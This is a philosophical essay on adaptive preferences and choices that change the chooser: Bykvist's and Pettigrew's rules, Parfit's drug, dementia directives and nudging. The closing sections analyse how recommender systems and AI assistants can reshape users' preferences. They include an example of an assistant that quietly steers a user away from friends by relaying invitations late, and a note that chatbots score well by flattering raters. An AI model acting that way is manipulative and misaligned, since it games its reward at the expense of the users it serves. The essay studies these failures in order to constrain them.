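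With that addition, the account gives a good reason for a husband not to treat Elena's consent as permission to do as he likes. It helps less in deciding what is good for her. If too little schooling has left her unable to judge what she would enjoy, she is just as unable whether prejudice or a flood limited her schooling. Similarly, it made no difference to Beth's good whether her new values came from a dean or from lightning.

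### Adjusting, bargaining and disabled people's testimony

Several philosophers think the whole discussion is too suspicious of people who adapt. Sen himself says that "cutting desires to shape" makes sense for people with few prospects, because it can save them from serious disappointment. Someone who stops longing for what she will never have is happier and has more attention for the rest of her life. Defenders of such preferences have proposed letting the person's own appraisal decide which adaptations are good. This works for the violinist, but it doesn't settle Elena's case, because the doubt was about her appraisal.

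Another reply is that observers often see adaptation where there is none. Uma Narayan (2002) discusses women in a Muslim community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and veil themselves in public. They know that this limits their education and freedom of movement, and that it brings them standing and respect. Narayan thinks they are bargaining within narrow limits, and that outsiders who take them for dupes have not listened to them. Harriet Baber (2007) makes a related logical point. Elena prefers her marriage to being alone without money, and she might also prefer a more equal marriage without being inconsistent. If a more equal marriage is not available, she will stay, and an observer who sees only that she stays may conclude that she likes being subordinate.

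This explains some of Nussbaum's own cases rather well. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for lower pay, and she did not protest because she knew protesting would change nothing. Nussbaum classes this with adaptation, partly because Jayamma seemed to have no sense that anybody was wronging her. But a person can stay silent about low pay without preferring it, and we can find out whether she prefers it by asking her about pay she cannot get. Elena is different because she disapproves even of her own resentment. Bargaining might explain why she washes the dishes, but not why she thinks she ought to enjoy it.

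Elizabeth Barnes (2009) argued that people can be too quick to call a preference adaptive. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that being disabled does not make them worse off. Others often dismiss this testimony as adaptation. They are assuming that disability is bad for people, but these disabled people deny that, so the assumption can't be a reason to ignore what they say. Anyone could dismiss a woman who is glad to be a woman in the same way, by assuming that she would have been better off as a man.

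We can believe a deaf woman who says that her life goes well and still doubt the widows in Bengal, because the widows were answering a question about their health, and others can check such an answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates adaptation with people who are very sick but sincerely say that their health is fine. The deaf woman knows that she is deaf and is describing what it is like to live with deafness, which she is in a better position to know than the people who doubt her. To discount her claim, they would need evidence other than her contentment that living with a disability had damaged her judgement.

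Dale Dorsey argues that adaptive preferences are a red herring, because whatever is wrong with one can be explained without mentioning that it is adaptive. The fox has a false belief about the grapes. Elena may know too little about other lives, or her views about fairness may conflict with her views about wives. If neither is true of her, Dorsey sees no reason to fault her preference for being adaptive. This seems right as an objection to a constitutive view that excludes all adaptive preferences, since such a view would also exclude the violinist's love of conducting.

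On the evidence reading, origins still matter because they affect how likely someone was to approve whether or not the role suits them. Suppose that in Elena's village 98 per cent of the wives whom the role suits approve of it, and so do 90 per cent of those whom it does not suit. If Nora starts out thinking it equally likely that the role suits Elena or not, Elena's approval should raise the probability that it does to only 52 per cent, while her disapproval would raise the probability that it does not to 83 per cent. Because custom leads nearly all the wives to approve, a complaint is much stronger evidence than approval. Elena's passing resentment of the dishes is not a considered complaint, but it deserves more attention than she gives it.

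### Discounting a preference without overriding it

Elena's approval has barely changed Nora's opinion, which is now at 52 per cent, and it has certainly not shown that the role is bad for her aunt. Saying that someone else may decide for her would be a further step. The argument from respect applies even to people who judge their own good poorly, provided that they are competent adults.

Sen's distinction between well-being and agency is a reason for caution about treating Elena's endorsement only as a report on her own good. Agency is a person's pursuit of whatever goals she has, which may have little to do with her own benefit. Elena might agree that eating first would be better for her and still prefer to eat last, because she cares about her husband's standing with his guests. We could then learn a lot about her aims from her endorsement, but little about her well-being.

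Nussbaum tries to respect both by making capabilities the political goal. Governments should ensure that women can eat well, earn money and move about freely, then let them decide whether to do so. The Pomona notes point out a problem with this approach. If a woman's preferences are malformed, she will still act on them when she has more freedom, and nothing will improve until they change. The notes suggest that education could change them, since children are legitimate objects of paternalism, but add that people will then dispute who should control the schools. That kind of education comes too late for Elena, who is sixty, and Nora can only offer her something and see what she does with it.

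An offer of this sort can do harm, even when it adds an option and removes none. If Nora opens a bank account in her aunt Elena's name and pays some money into it, and Elena's husband finds out, Elena will have to live with his reaction. Elena knows him far better than Nora does, so Nora should ask her first and take a refusal seriously, even though it would not show that Elena is content.

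## Drugs, new experiences and the choice between earlier and later preferences

Elena has only ever had one view of marriage, but other people come to condemn a life they once approved of. *Prudence* (Bricker 2014), an essay that first appeared in 1980, describes a man who achieves all the goals he set himself in his youth. In old age he looks back with disgust and believes he wasted his youth on vain pursuits. His life went well by his early standard and badly by his late one.

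His regret may mean only that he now cares about different things, not that he has learned anything. If he reflected carefully both times, the quality of his reflection gives us no reason to prefer either verdict. The problem is worse for someone who has yet to choose, if her choice will determine which standard she ends up with.

### Choices that change the person who judges them

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagines a philosopher who can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. She will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. Each row of the table shows how she would rate both lives if she were leading the one named on the left. A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent. The scores are Bykvist's, and the labels are one way of matching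 them to his story.

| | Rating of Oxford | Rating of Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| If she moves to Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If she moves to Sweden | 6 | 8 |

His other example is a bachelor who is thinking of getting married. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that his own falls short, and prefer being single. If he stays single, he will keep his easier standards and prefer being married.

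| | Rating of marriage | Rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If he marries | −2 | 0 |
| If he stays single | 8 | 6 |

Under the rule "do what you will endorse once you have done it", the philosopher may make either move, because she would endorse whichever she made, but the bachelor has no acceptable choice, because he would regret either one. One could instead let the preferences a person actually ends up with decide, which would make Oxford best for the philosopher if she goes to Oxford and Sweden best if she goes to Sweden. Bykvist objects that she would then have to predict her choice before she could work out what to choose, and that once she had predicted it, she would have nothing left to deliberate about.

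A more modest rule is to follow the two possible selves wherever they agree. But suppose the philosopher would rate Oxford 8 and Sweden 6 if she moved to Sweden, and her other ratings stay the same. Both selves now prefer Oxford, yet she would be indifferent to her life in Oxford and would like her life in Sweden. With three possible lives, following agreement between pairs of selves can even lead in a circle, as Francene's preferences did, although each self ranks the lives consistently.

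Bykvist concludes that each possible self should have a say only about the life she would be leading. The philosopher should move to Sweden, because she would rate life there at 8 if she lived there, and life in Oxford at 0 if she lived in Oxford. The bachelor should stay single, because he would rate single life at 6 if he were single, and marriage at −2 if he were married, even though he will always wish he had married.

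An example in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) makes this look sensible, though it sounds perverse. A cafeteria offers two menus, each starting with a pill. The first pill makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and dessert is the sorbet. The second pill makes her hate both, though she hates the ice cream slightly less, and dessert is the ice cream. She will prefer the ice cream with either menu, but she should obviously choose the first menu and eat something she loves.

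The example is less helpful for ideals. A person who likes sorbet usually wants it only for as long as he likes it. But Bykvist points out that someone can want to be honest in the future even if by then he has become dishonest. As the honest man sees it now, the contentment he would feel as a liar is no reason to become one. Bykvist could answer that he is asking about well-being, not morality. That deals with honesty, but a surgeon may feel the same way about her skill, which she considers part of her own good.

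Bykvist also assumes that all the attitudes he compares are rational, autonomous and authentic. Without that assumption, his rule would favour whichever option produced the most enthusiastic self, and Beth's dean could defend the brainwashing by pointing to her high ratings afterwards. Anyone applying the rule must therefore first decide, on other grounds, whether her new preferences count.

### A drug that creates a desire and satisfies it

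The philosopher Derek Parfit described a purer case of a created preference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines offering to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself. It would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but he will give you all the drug you need. The injections are not pleasant either, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

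Someone offered an addictive drug with a reliable daily supply would gain a very strong desire, and its satisfaction, every day. If a person's good were the sum of her satisfied desires, each weighted by its strength, accepting would make her much better off. Most people would refuse. Parfit took this as a reason to look instead at global desires, which concern how one's life goes as a whole or over a large part of it. Someone who compares her whole life with and without the addiction would probably prefer not to be an addict, even with a reliable supply.

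Bykvist suggests another explanation for the lack of benefit. People prefer not having a headache to having one, but most are neutral about not having one. If someone acquired a new desire not to have headaches, satisfying it would add nothing good to her life. Similarly, the addict may mind going without the injection but see nothing good in having it, in which case each dose only keeps her from something bad.

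Now suppose that a modified version of the drug also makes people approve of their lives as addicts. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, they want to have the craving, and when they compare whole lives, they prefer the one with the injections. Global desires no longer explain what is wrong with the offer, and Bykvist's rule would recommend accepting it unless the new approval fails his test of authenticity. Yet the addict's days contain the same work, friends and pleasures as before, plus an injection. It is hard to see how approving of the injection could make it a benefit.

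A subjectivist might say that anyone who approves of her life that strongly must also get some satisfaction from it. Even if so, a hedonist can agree that the satisfaction is good for her without giving the approval any authority of its own. The case is among the best evidence that endorsement alone doesn't make something good for a person, but it doesn't count against created desires in general. Someone who takes up the cello at forty also acquires a desire and then satisfies it, but she gets pleasure, skill and company from playing.

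### The same person in two states

Real drugs change how people value things from one hour to the next. In 2007 Gary Badger and colleagues reported a small study in which they asked opioid-dependent patients receiving buprenorphine as treatment to choose between an extra dose and various sums of money. The patients valued the extra dose more highly just before their regular medication, when they were craving, than just afterwards, even when they would not receive the extra dose for another five days.

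A patient's craving today has little to do with how much she will need a dose five days from now, so if she values that dose differently when craving and when calm, at least one valuation must be a poor forecast. The study shows that her state affects her valuation, but not which state gives the more accurate one. A craving patient can forget that craving ends, and a calm one can forget how bad it is. Watson's proposal to ask people about a desire before it arises and after it passes relies on the calm valuation, so it is open to the second error.

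In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Electrical brain stimulation let him move much more freely but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Medication did not control the mania, and his doctors could find no stimulator setting that improved his movement without making him manic. With the stimulator off, he was calm but so disabled that he would have had to live in a nursing home, mostly in bed. The doctors considered him competent to decide only in that state, so they switched the stimulator off and asked him to choose. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

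Because this man's doctors could switch him between his two states, neither was his later self in any lasting sense. The doctors chose which state to consult him in on grounds of competence. When calm, he endorsed being able to move but not the judgement he would have when manic, and he accepted hospital care because he expected that judgement to be bad. His example shows that a person can sensibly choose to enter a condition in which he would not trust his own decisions.

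However, he could think most clearly in the state he had most reason to want to escape. His immobility may have made him underestimate how badly life with mania would go, much as present craving affected what the patients would give for a dose days later. The doctors could not ask him in a third state, but he at least knew both conditions from experience.

### Experiences nobody can try first

People facing a large change in their lives often have no such experience to go on. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and also change her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child. Before the birth, a woman can't imagine what being a parent will be like for her or tell which preferences she will have afterwards, so Paul thinks she cannot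 choose rationally by imagining each future and picking the one she would value more.

A woman deciding whether to have a child could ask parents how good it is. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that a person can learn from others how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Pettigrew turns this into a calculation in which the woman treats her own future values as uncertain. If 40 per cent of the parents who were once much like her value parenthood at 2, and 60 per cent value it at 4, its expected value for her is 3.2, which she can compare with the value of remaining childless. Paul replies that a choice based on statistics about other people would not be authentic, because she would not be relying on her own grasp of what she was choosing.

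Testimony works well for many questions, such as how tired new parents are, but less well for deciding which preferences to go by. Parents who say the lost sleep was worth it are using values that parenthood gave them, and contented childless people are using values that their own lives have reinforced. Asking more people of either kind would give a prospective parent a more precise estimate of how she will feel, but she still would not know whose values to use.

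Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, whether or not they will enjoy it. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to taste an unfamiliar fruit, but it is less useful when both options would reveal something, as Oxford and Sweden would. It also gives the decision to the present self, whose curiosity may be slight compared with everything else at stake.

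In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard objects to the idea that such a change happens all at once after a decision. A student in a music class may want to love the music, know that she doesn't yet hear what others hear in it, and work at it for years. She barely grasps the music's value, so it can't fully motivate her, and she relies on other incentives too, such as a promise of chocolate if she listens to the end. But she would be disappointed if the chocolate were all she got. Callard thinks the student treats the person she is trying to become as the better judge, and that this makes her efforts rational even though she can't yet explain properly what they are for.

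This describes many good changes more accurately than the idea of a leap does. The student learns gradually, so she can stop if the music still bores her. But a recruit to a sect may also feel that the elders see something he has not yet learned to see, and may be just as grateful once he sees it. The comparison supports deferring to the later self only if there is something valuable to learn. An objectivist can say that music is worth loving and the sect's doctrine is not, while a subjectivist has to distinguish them by how they were taught.

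### Expecting to be glad

Someone who cannot settle whose values are right may still think she should go ahead because she will be glad she did. Pettigrew compares two cases. In the first, a person wonders whether to go for a run or watch a film, thinks "If I go for a run, I'll be glad I did it", and goes for the run. In the second, Deborah wants a child but has a virus that, if she conceives now, will very probably cause the child to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without this risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and would not exchange it for any other, so she will be glad she did it. But this clearly does not justify conceiving now.

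Harman (2009) discusses cases like Deborah's in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. Harman thinks a mother who loves her child can reasonably be glad that the child exists, even though she had better reason to wait. Her love gives her a reason for a preference that she had no reason to have before the child existed. So she can predict that she will reasonably be glad of her choice without learning that the choice is a good one.

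Pettigrew agrees about Deborah, but he also rejects the reasoning about the run unless the runner adds further premises. He thinks the argument leaves out what a person wants now and compares the wrong things. Suppose Nora is choosing between a bleak novel and a frothy one and has no present preference. After reading the bleak one, she would rate it 3 and the frothy one 1. After reading the frothy one, she would rate it 9 and the bleak one 5. She would be glad of either choice, but gladder of the frothy one. Like Bykvist, Pettigrew would have her compare the rating she would give each novel just after reading it, 9 for the frothy one and 3 for the bleak one.

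If someone would be glad whatever they chose, their gladness is also weak evidence for a particular choice, as with the wives in Elena's village, who nearly all approved of their role. People tend to become more satisfied with an outcome when they can no longer change it, and they usually don't expect this. Nora's father may have told himself that she would be glad one day, and she is, but she might well have been just as glad to be a cellist. The runner's reasoning is better than Deborah's because he can say what he will be glad about, such as sleeping well, and he already wants that.

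### Choosing whose preferences count

The simplest rule is to let the present self decide. Yoaav Isaacs defends it as standard decision theory, in which an agent acts on her present beliefs and preferences, including any preferences about her future. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right to find this kind of view too narrow, because a person's future reasons sometimes have authority over what she should do now.

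Two of Pettigrew's examples show where the rule does well and where it does badly. If Erik pays an extra £50 this month, his pension scheme will send him to a theme park full of terrifying rides when he is ninety. He would love the rides now but probably won't at that age. Fernando's scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. If he accepts, he cannot withdraw later. He wants to accept now, but he knows he will prefer to leave the money to his children when he retires.

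It would be silly for Erik to pay for a trip he will hate just because he likes such rides today. He presumably wants the rides only if he will enjoy them, so his present desire gives him no reason to buy the trip. Fernando has a much stronger case for signing, because he wants the money to reach people who need it whether or not he still cares about them at sixty-five. A present preference therefore has more claim to bind a later self when it doesn't depend on that self still sharing it. This supports Fernando's choice, but it doesn't show that giving the money away is better for *him*.

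Letting the later self decide works for Erik and the music student, but it fails as a general rule. The philosopher has two possible later selves, and anyone who can change a person's values could use the rule to justify the change afterwards. Letting the better-informed self decide avoids some of these problems, but the fiddler and the Oxford philosopher each know a different life from the inside, so neither is better informed overall. Even when one self does know more, that gives her no special authority about which ends to pursue.

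Pettigrew would instead give every self some influence. He compares a person's past, present and future selves to the members of an organization, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self should rely on her current beliefs about the facts, but value each outcome at a weighted average of the values her different selves assign to it.

His example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently values independence a little less than conformity, though more than police work would allow. Suppose that her past and present selves both value a life in the police at 2, and that her future self would value it at 18 after absorbing the outlook of her colleagues. All her selves on the other path value conservation work at 6. If w is the weight of her future self in the police, then that life is worth

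2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w,

which is more than 6 only if w is greater than ¼.

| Weight of her future self | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 8.4 | 6 |

Bykvist designed his rule for lives in which a person's attitudes never change, but if Aneri applied it to her future selves, she would compare only the 18 with the 6. Pettigrew's method also counts what she thinks now, which seems right for a career she would start with distaste. Both methods require the numbers of different selves to be on the same scale. A future Aneri should not win the comparison just because she expresses everything more strongly.

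The weights are harder to justify. Pettigrew suggests that they should reflect how closely a self is connected to the present one through shared memories and beliefs, benefits received from past sacrifices, and similar values. This protects Fernando, because if his future self became much more opposed to charity, that self's values would be further from his own and so receive less weight. Pettigrew expects the stronger opposition and the lower weight to balance, but they do so only if the weight falls quickly enough as the opposition grows.

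The same feature makes it difficult to choose a large change for the better. The more Aneri would come to love police work, the further her values would have to move, and the less her future satisfaction would count. A bigot who considered living among the people he despises would likewise have a reason to discount the tolerant man he might become. Weighting future selves by similarity discourages both corruption and growth, because the weights depend only on how far a person's values would move. And since the present self sets the weights, Pettigrew's method gives that self more control than the picture of an organization suggests.

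### Dementia and the earlier self

Doctors and families face this conflict when a person with dementia no longer cares about something that once mattered greatly to her. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed music, painted the same simple picture every day, and liked peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin asked what her doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed an advance directive (instructions a competent person gives for her medical care after she loses competence) refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got while she had Alzheimer's. He thought they should respect it, although that could mean letting a contented woman die.

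Dworkin's argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Margo still has experiential interests, which are interests in having agreeable experiences. Critical interests concern what makes a life genuinely better, such as achievement or living up to an ideal. He held that nothing serves a person's critical interests unless she endorses its value. Because Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, he looked to the view she held when she could.

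The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejects this. She thinks a patient's interests depend on the capacities the patient has now, so it makes no sense to say that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of someone who can no longer care about it (Franklin-Hall, 2024, *Remaining True to Ourselves*). The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that former values can matter, but only later in the illness than Dworkin thought. At first she argued that a person's present outlook keeps its authority as long as the person can value anything and give some account of why it is good. She later required only the capacity to care about something in a sustained way.

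Franklin-Hall asks why a person's former values should count only once she has lost a capacity. If they have authority, they should presumably count for healthy people too, and if they have none, losing a capacity should not restore it. He answers that a healthy person is accountable for giving up a value. She can still understand what she used to care about and why, so she has changed her mind. If dementia has taken away that understanding, she has not changed her mind, and the old value remains her last real judgment. Unlike Jaworska, he thinks this can be true of one value while the person still has plenty of others.

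He sets advance directives aside, because decisions about life and death raise further issues, and looks at smaller cases. Mr Amato lives fairly contentedly in a care home, where he walks around half dressed and has little privacy. He doesn't mind, but he used to think both propriety and privacy essential to a dignified life. Ms Bell has been joyfully giving family heirlooms to neighbours and friends, although keeping them in the family once meant a great deal to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, she jokes and changes the subject.

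The distinction between changing one's mind and losing the ability to consider a question is sound. It explains why Bricker's old man can disown his youthful goals, while Mr Amato has not disowned privacy. But it shows only that the former value still counts, not how much. The staff can help Mr Amato dress and close his door with little effect on anything he now enjoys. Stopping Ms Bell would take away one of her pleasures to honour a wish she may no longer understand. The argument from alienation also has some force in her case, because a good she is indifferent to today may not benefit her today, however strongly she once endorsed it.

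The stakes are far higher for Margo, and neither her earlier nor her later self is well placed to judge the other. When she signed the directive, she understood her values but had never lived with dementia, and she may have expected to be miserable when in fact she came to enjoy music and painting. With dementia, she knows what her days are like but cannot weigh them against the ideals that led her to sign. People who write a directive could therefore return to it soon after a diagnosis, when they have begun to learn what the illness is like and can still explain what they want and why.

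## When those who rely on the endorsement can also shape it

Nobody made Margo ill to win her approval, but some people gain when another person's wishes change, because their job is to satisfy those wishes. Suppose the manager of Mr Amato's care home earns a bonus for every resident who says he is content. She could hire enough staff for the residents to wash and dress in private. It would be cheaper to have the existing staff joke about prudishness until the residents stop minding the lack of privacy. The residents would then be sincerely content, and she would earn the same bonus.

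### Changing the wish instead of the world

Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* discusses this problem for preference utilitarianism, the view that an action is morally good if and only if it maximizes the overall satisfaction of preferences. A preference is satisfied when it matches the facts, so an action can satisfy it by changing either the facts or the preference.

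Changing a preference is sometimes kinder than trying to satisfy it. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents can do more for her by interesting her in painting than by paying for singing lessons. She might want nobody to interfere with her ambition, but Zinke points out that this higher-order preference can be changed first. Changing the ambition then doesn't go against anything she still wants. The same two-stage trick was available to Beth's dean.

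Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Using the machine on everyone would maximize satisfaction and leave the rest of the world as it was. Most people find this a poor way to help anyone. Zinke considers a rule that gives priority to people's actual preferences and allows changing them only when they can't be satisfied. But the rule seems to rest on respect for autonomy, and a theory that values only satisfaction has no obvious way to justify that respect.

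Subjectivists about well-being face a similar difficulty. In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would replace his love of his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking with desires for things like mindless work and television, and leave him more satisfied over his lifetime. He thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. John Rawls had earlier complained that people who care only about their overall satisfaction must be ready to abandon any attachment when a new one seems likely to bring more satisfaction. Dorsey has explored the idea that a person may have a duty to honour her attachments.

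One reply is to count only the preferences a person had before the influence. This resembles the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan about population, that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, it is good to satisfy a preference but not to create one in order to satisfy it. The pill would then be bad for Arneson, because it frustrates his old attachments and the new satisfactions don't make up for that. The reply also applies to the version of Parfit's drug that makes addicts approve of their addiction.

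A better version counts the preferences a person will have whatever the influencer does. If Nora doesn't care about quiet now but is certain to want it at sixty, someone planning her pension should take that into account. But this version gives no weight to the music student's later love of music if she would never have acquired it without the class. For Bykvist's philosopher, who will come to prefer either Oxford or Sweden depending on where she goes, it discards both later preferences and may leave little basis for a choice. It also has to be applied before the influence takes effect. Once the residents have stopped minding, a new manager who asks what they want will learn only their changed preferences.

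### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments and employers face a milder form of the problem when they choose a default, the option people get if they do nothing. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say their proposals should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden's *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of this phrase. On the first, people want to choose differently but lack the self-control. This reading makes good sense but covers few cases. The second appeals to error-free preferences, which Sugden doubts exist. It covers many more cases but no longer distinguishes nudging from ordinary paternalism.

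Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that he and Thaler openly accept a mild paternalism about means, and that the phrase limits it. He sorts nudges into three groups. Some help people do what they already want, as when a doctor's text messages remind a forgetful patient to take his medicine. Others help people with a self-control problem they admit to. In the third group, people had no clear preference beforehand, or the nudge changed the preference they had.

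Mary belongs to the third group. Her employer can enrol her by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover, and she will prefer whichever she gets. Both defaults make her better off as judged by herself, so the standard doesn't settle which her employer should choose. Sunstein accepts this, and thinks policymakers must then look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He adds that the standard still excludes some options, such as a plan Mary would dislike even after getting it.

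That limit is weakest when a default completely changes people's judgement, which is when the limit matters most. Such a default will pass the standard, while one that leaves people resentful fails. Sunstein himself recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

In a second paper, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) objects that if a person's judgement varies with the context, it cannot determine which context they should make it in. Sunstein's example is Thomas, who agrees to an operation when his doctor stresses what he would lose by refusing it, but would refuse if the doctor stressed what he would lose by having it. Sugden adds that shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that describes it the other way and wish he had refused.

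The two also disagree about how many people want help with self-control. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 per cent agreed that they had some issue with it. Sugden replies that the question covered any issue, however small. He adds that it opened by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, and that this wording is itself a nudge. He prefers to look at how many people use devices that restrain them, and cites a betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where a "panic button" led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the users gamble more than they want to.

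Sugden's point about Thomas suggests that asking Mary whether she is satisfied with her plan is not enough. Her employer could test her approval by showing her both plans with neither marked as the default. If she then chooses the other plan, her earlier approval depended on the default. If she sticks with the one she has, she may have good reasons, or she may just have got used to it. The choices of people with similar needs who never had a default would help to separate these explanations.

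### Preferences about being changed

A default is the same for everyone and rarely changes, whereas recommender systems, which select videos, songs or news for each user, keep adjusting to what the user does. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting feedback loop. The system infers what someone likes from her clicks and shows her more of it. What she is shown can change what she likes, and her next clicks then seem to confirm the inference.

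It is harder to show how much this happens in practice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the selection of posts they saw changed the emotions they expressed. That result doesn't show that their preferences changed, let alone that they had considered any new ones.

Franklin and colleagues think designers need to know users' meta-preferences and preference-change preferences as well as what users like. Meta-preferences are preferences about what to prefer, much like Frankfurt's higher-order desires. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences form. Nora might want to enjoy running, and be happy for a friend's enthusiasm to bring this about, but object if an app did it with images too brief to notice, even though she would then have the preference she wanted.

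These meta-preferences are useful because a person can state them before anyone tries to change her. But they may be unwise, as when someone refuses all influence out of stubbornness, and Franklin and colleagues themselves say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Meta-preferences can also change under influence, as in Zinke's reply about the teenager, so a record from before the influence began is better evidence than an answer given afterwards.

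### A reward function that can be influenced

Developers often train an AI system to maximize a reward function, a rule that gives a score to each action in each situation. When the score is meant to represent what a person wants, they usually treat her wants as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, s is the state of the world and θ is the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a affects what both will be next, with probabilities

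T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The reward function R_θ depends on the person's cognitive state θ, so the same action can score badly before the system changes her and well afterwards. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under R_θ for every cognitive state she could reach.

In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first showing scores −100 because Bob still dislikes it, and each later one scores 100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system acts three times.

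| Whose judgement sets the score | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | 300 | 0 |

Two of the three methods favour turning Bob into someone he did not want to become. Carroll and colleagues argue that both of these methods resemble existing practice. Recommender systems trained on clicks roughly maximize the first method's score, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots often learn from people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to the third method, and they can score well by flattering those people.

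Judging by the views Bob started with protects him here, but only because most readers share those views. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same method would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. The method can also change people in ways they come to hate. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

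Making the system ignore the future does not reliably help either. It rules out slow campaigns of persuasion, but a system that considers only the next click is still rewarded for a misleading headline, even though users will trust it less afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either leads to undesirable influence in some example or makes the system so cautious that it can hardly act. Their examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that these failures are possible, not that they are common. However, the examples assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences would change, an advantage real designers will not have.

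### A constraint that the influence can satisfy

Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system should improve its estimate of a person's well-being only within certain limits, one of which is reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole course of events up to time T, including what the system does and how the person changes, and let θ_T be her preferences at the end. D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with τ when she looks back. It is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The constraint is

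D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl,

where ε_refl is the amount of dissatisfaction allowed.

Suppose Nora lets an assistant arrange her evenings. She gives time with friends a weight of 0.8 and quiet time at home a weight of 0.2. Quiet evenings are easier to arrange, and the assistant's training rewards satisfying users with the least effort. It relays invitations late in the day, when she is tired, and always has a good film ready. It tells her nothing false. Over twelve months, her weights gradually reverse. She has been spending one evening a week with friends and six at home, and the only alternative was four with friends and three at home.

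| Nora's weights | One evening with friends, six at home | Four with friends, three at home |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (friends 0.8, quiet 0.2) | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| At the end (friends 0.2, quiet 0.8) | 5.0 | 3.2 |

If D_refl is the amount by which the alternative scores higher than what happened, it is 0 at the end, because she now prefers what happened. The constraint is therefore satisfied for any positive tolerance. Under her original weights, D_refl would have been 1.8.

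Kanwal and Tran do not rely on endorsement alone, so the case also has to get past their four other constraints.

**Inner coherence** limits the total conflict over time among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. If the assistant changed only what Nora feels like doing at seven in the evening, while she still valued friendship, this conflict might exceed the limit. If her values changed too, there would be little conflict. The constraint is therefore more likely to rule out a partial change than a thorough one.

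**Epistemic integrity** requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences not be expected to grow. It would block the assistant if the late invitations led her to think her friends had lost interest. It does not apply if she knows they haven't and has simply come to like staying in.

**Empowerment** requires the system to keep Nora's options open when it is uncertain what she wants. She loses an option when friends stop inviting her, so this might help, but Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it. It is also weakest when her preferences seem clear, as they do at both the start and the end.

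**Bounded influence** is the constraint most likely to rule out this case. It compares her preferences with those she would have had under a baseline policy, and limits both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps. If her weights would have stayed the same under the baseline, the gap in the weight on friends grows by 0.05 a month and reaches 0.6 after a year, and the monthly gaps add up to 3.9. Any limit on the sum below 3.9 would rule out the assistant's influence over the year. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit at each moment as a cap on the speed of change, but their formula caps her distance from the baseline. With a limit of 0.1, a cap on monthly change would let the assistant continue, but the formula would stop it in the third month.

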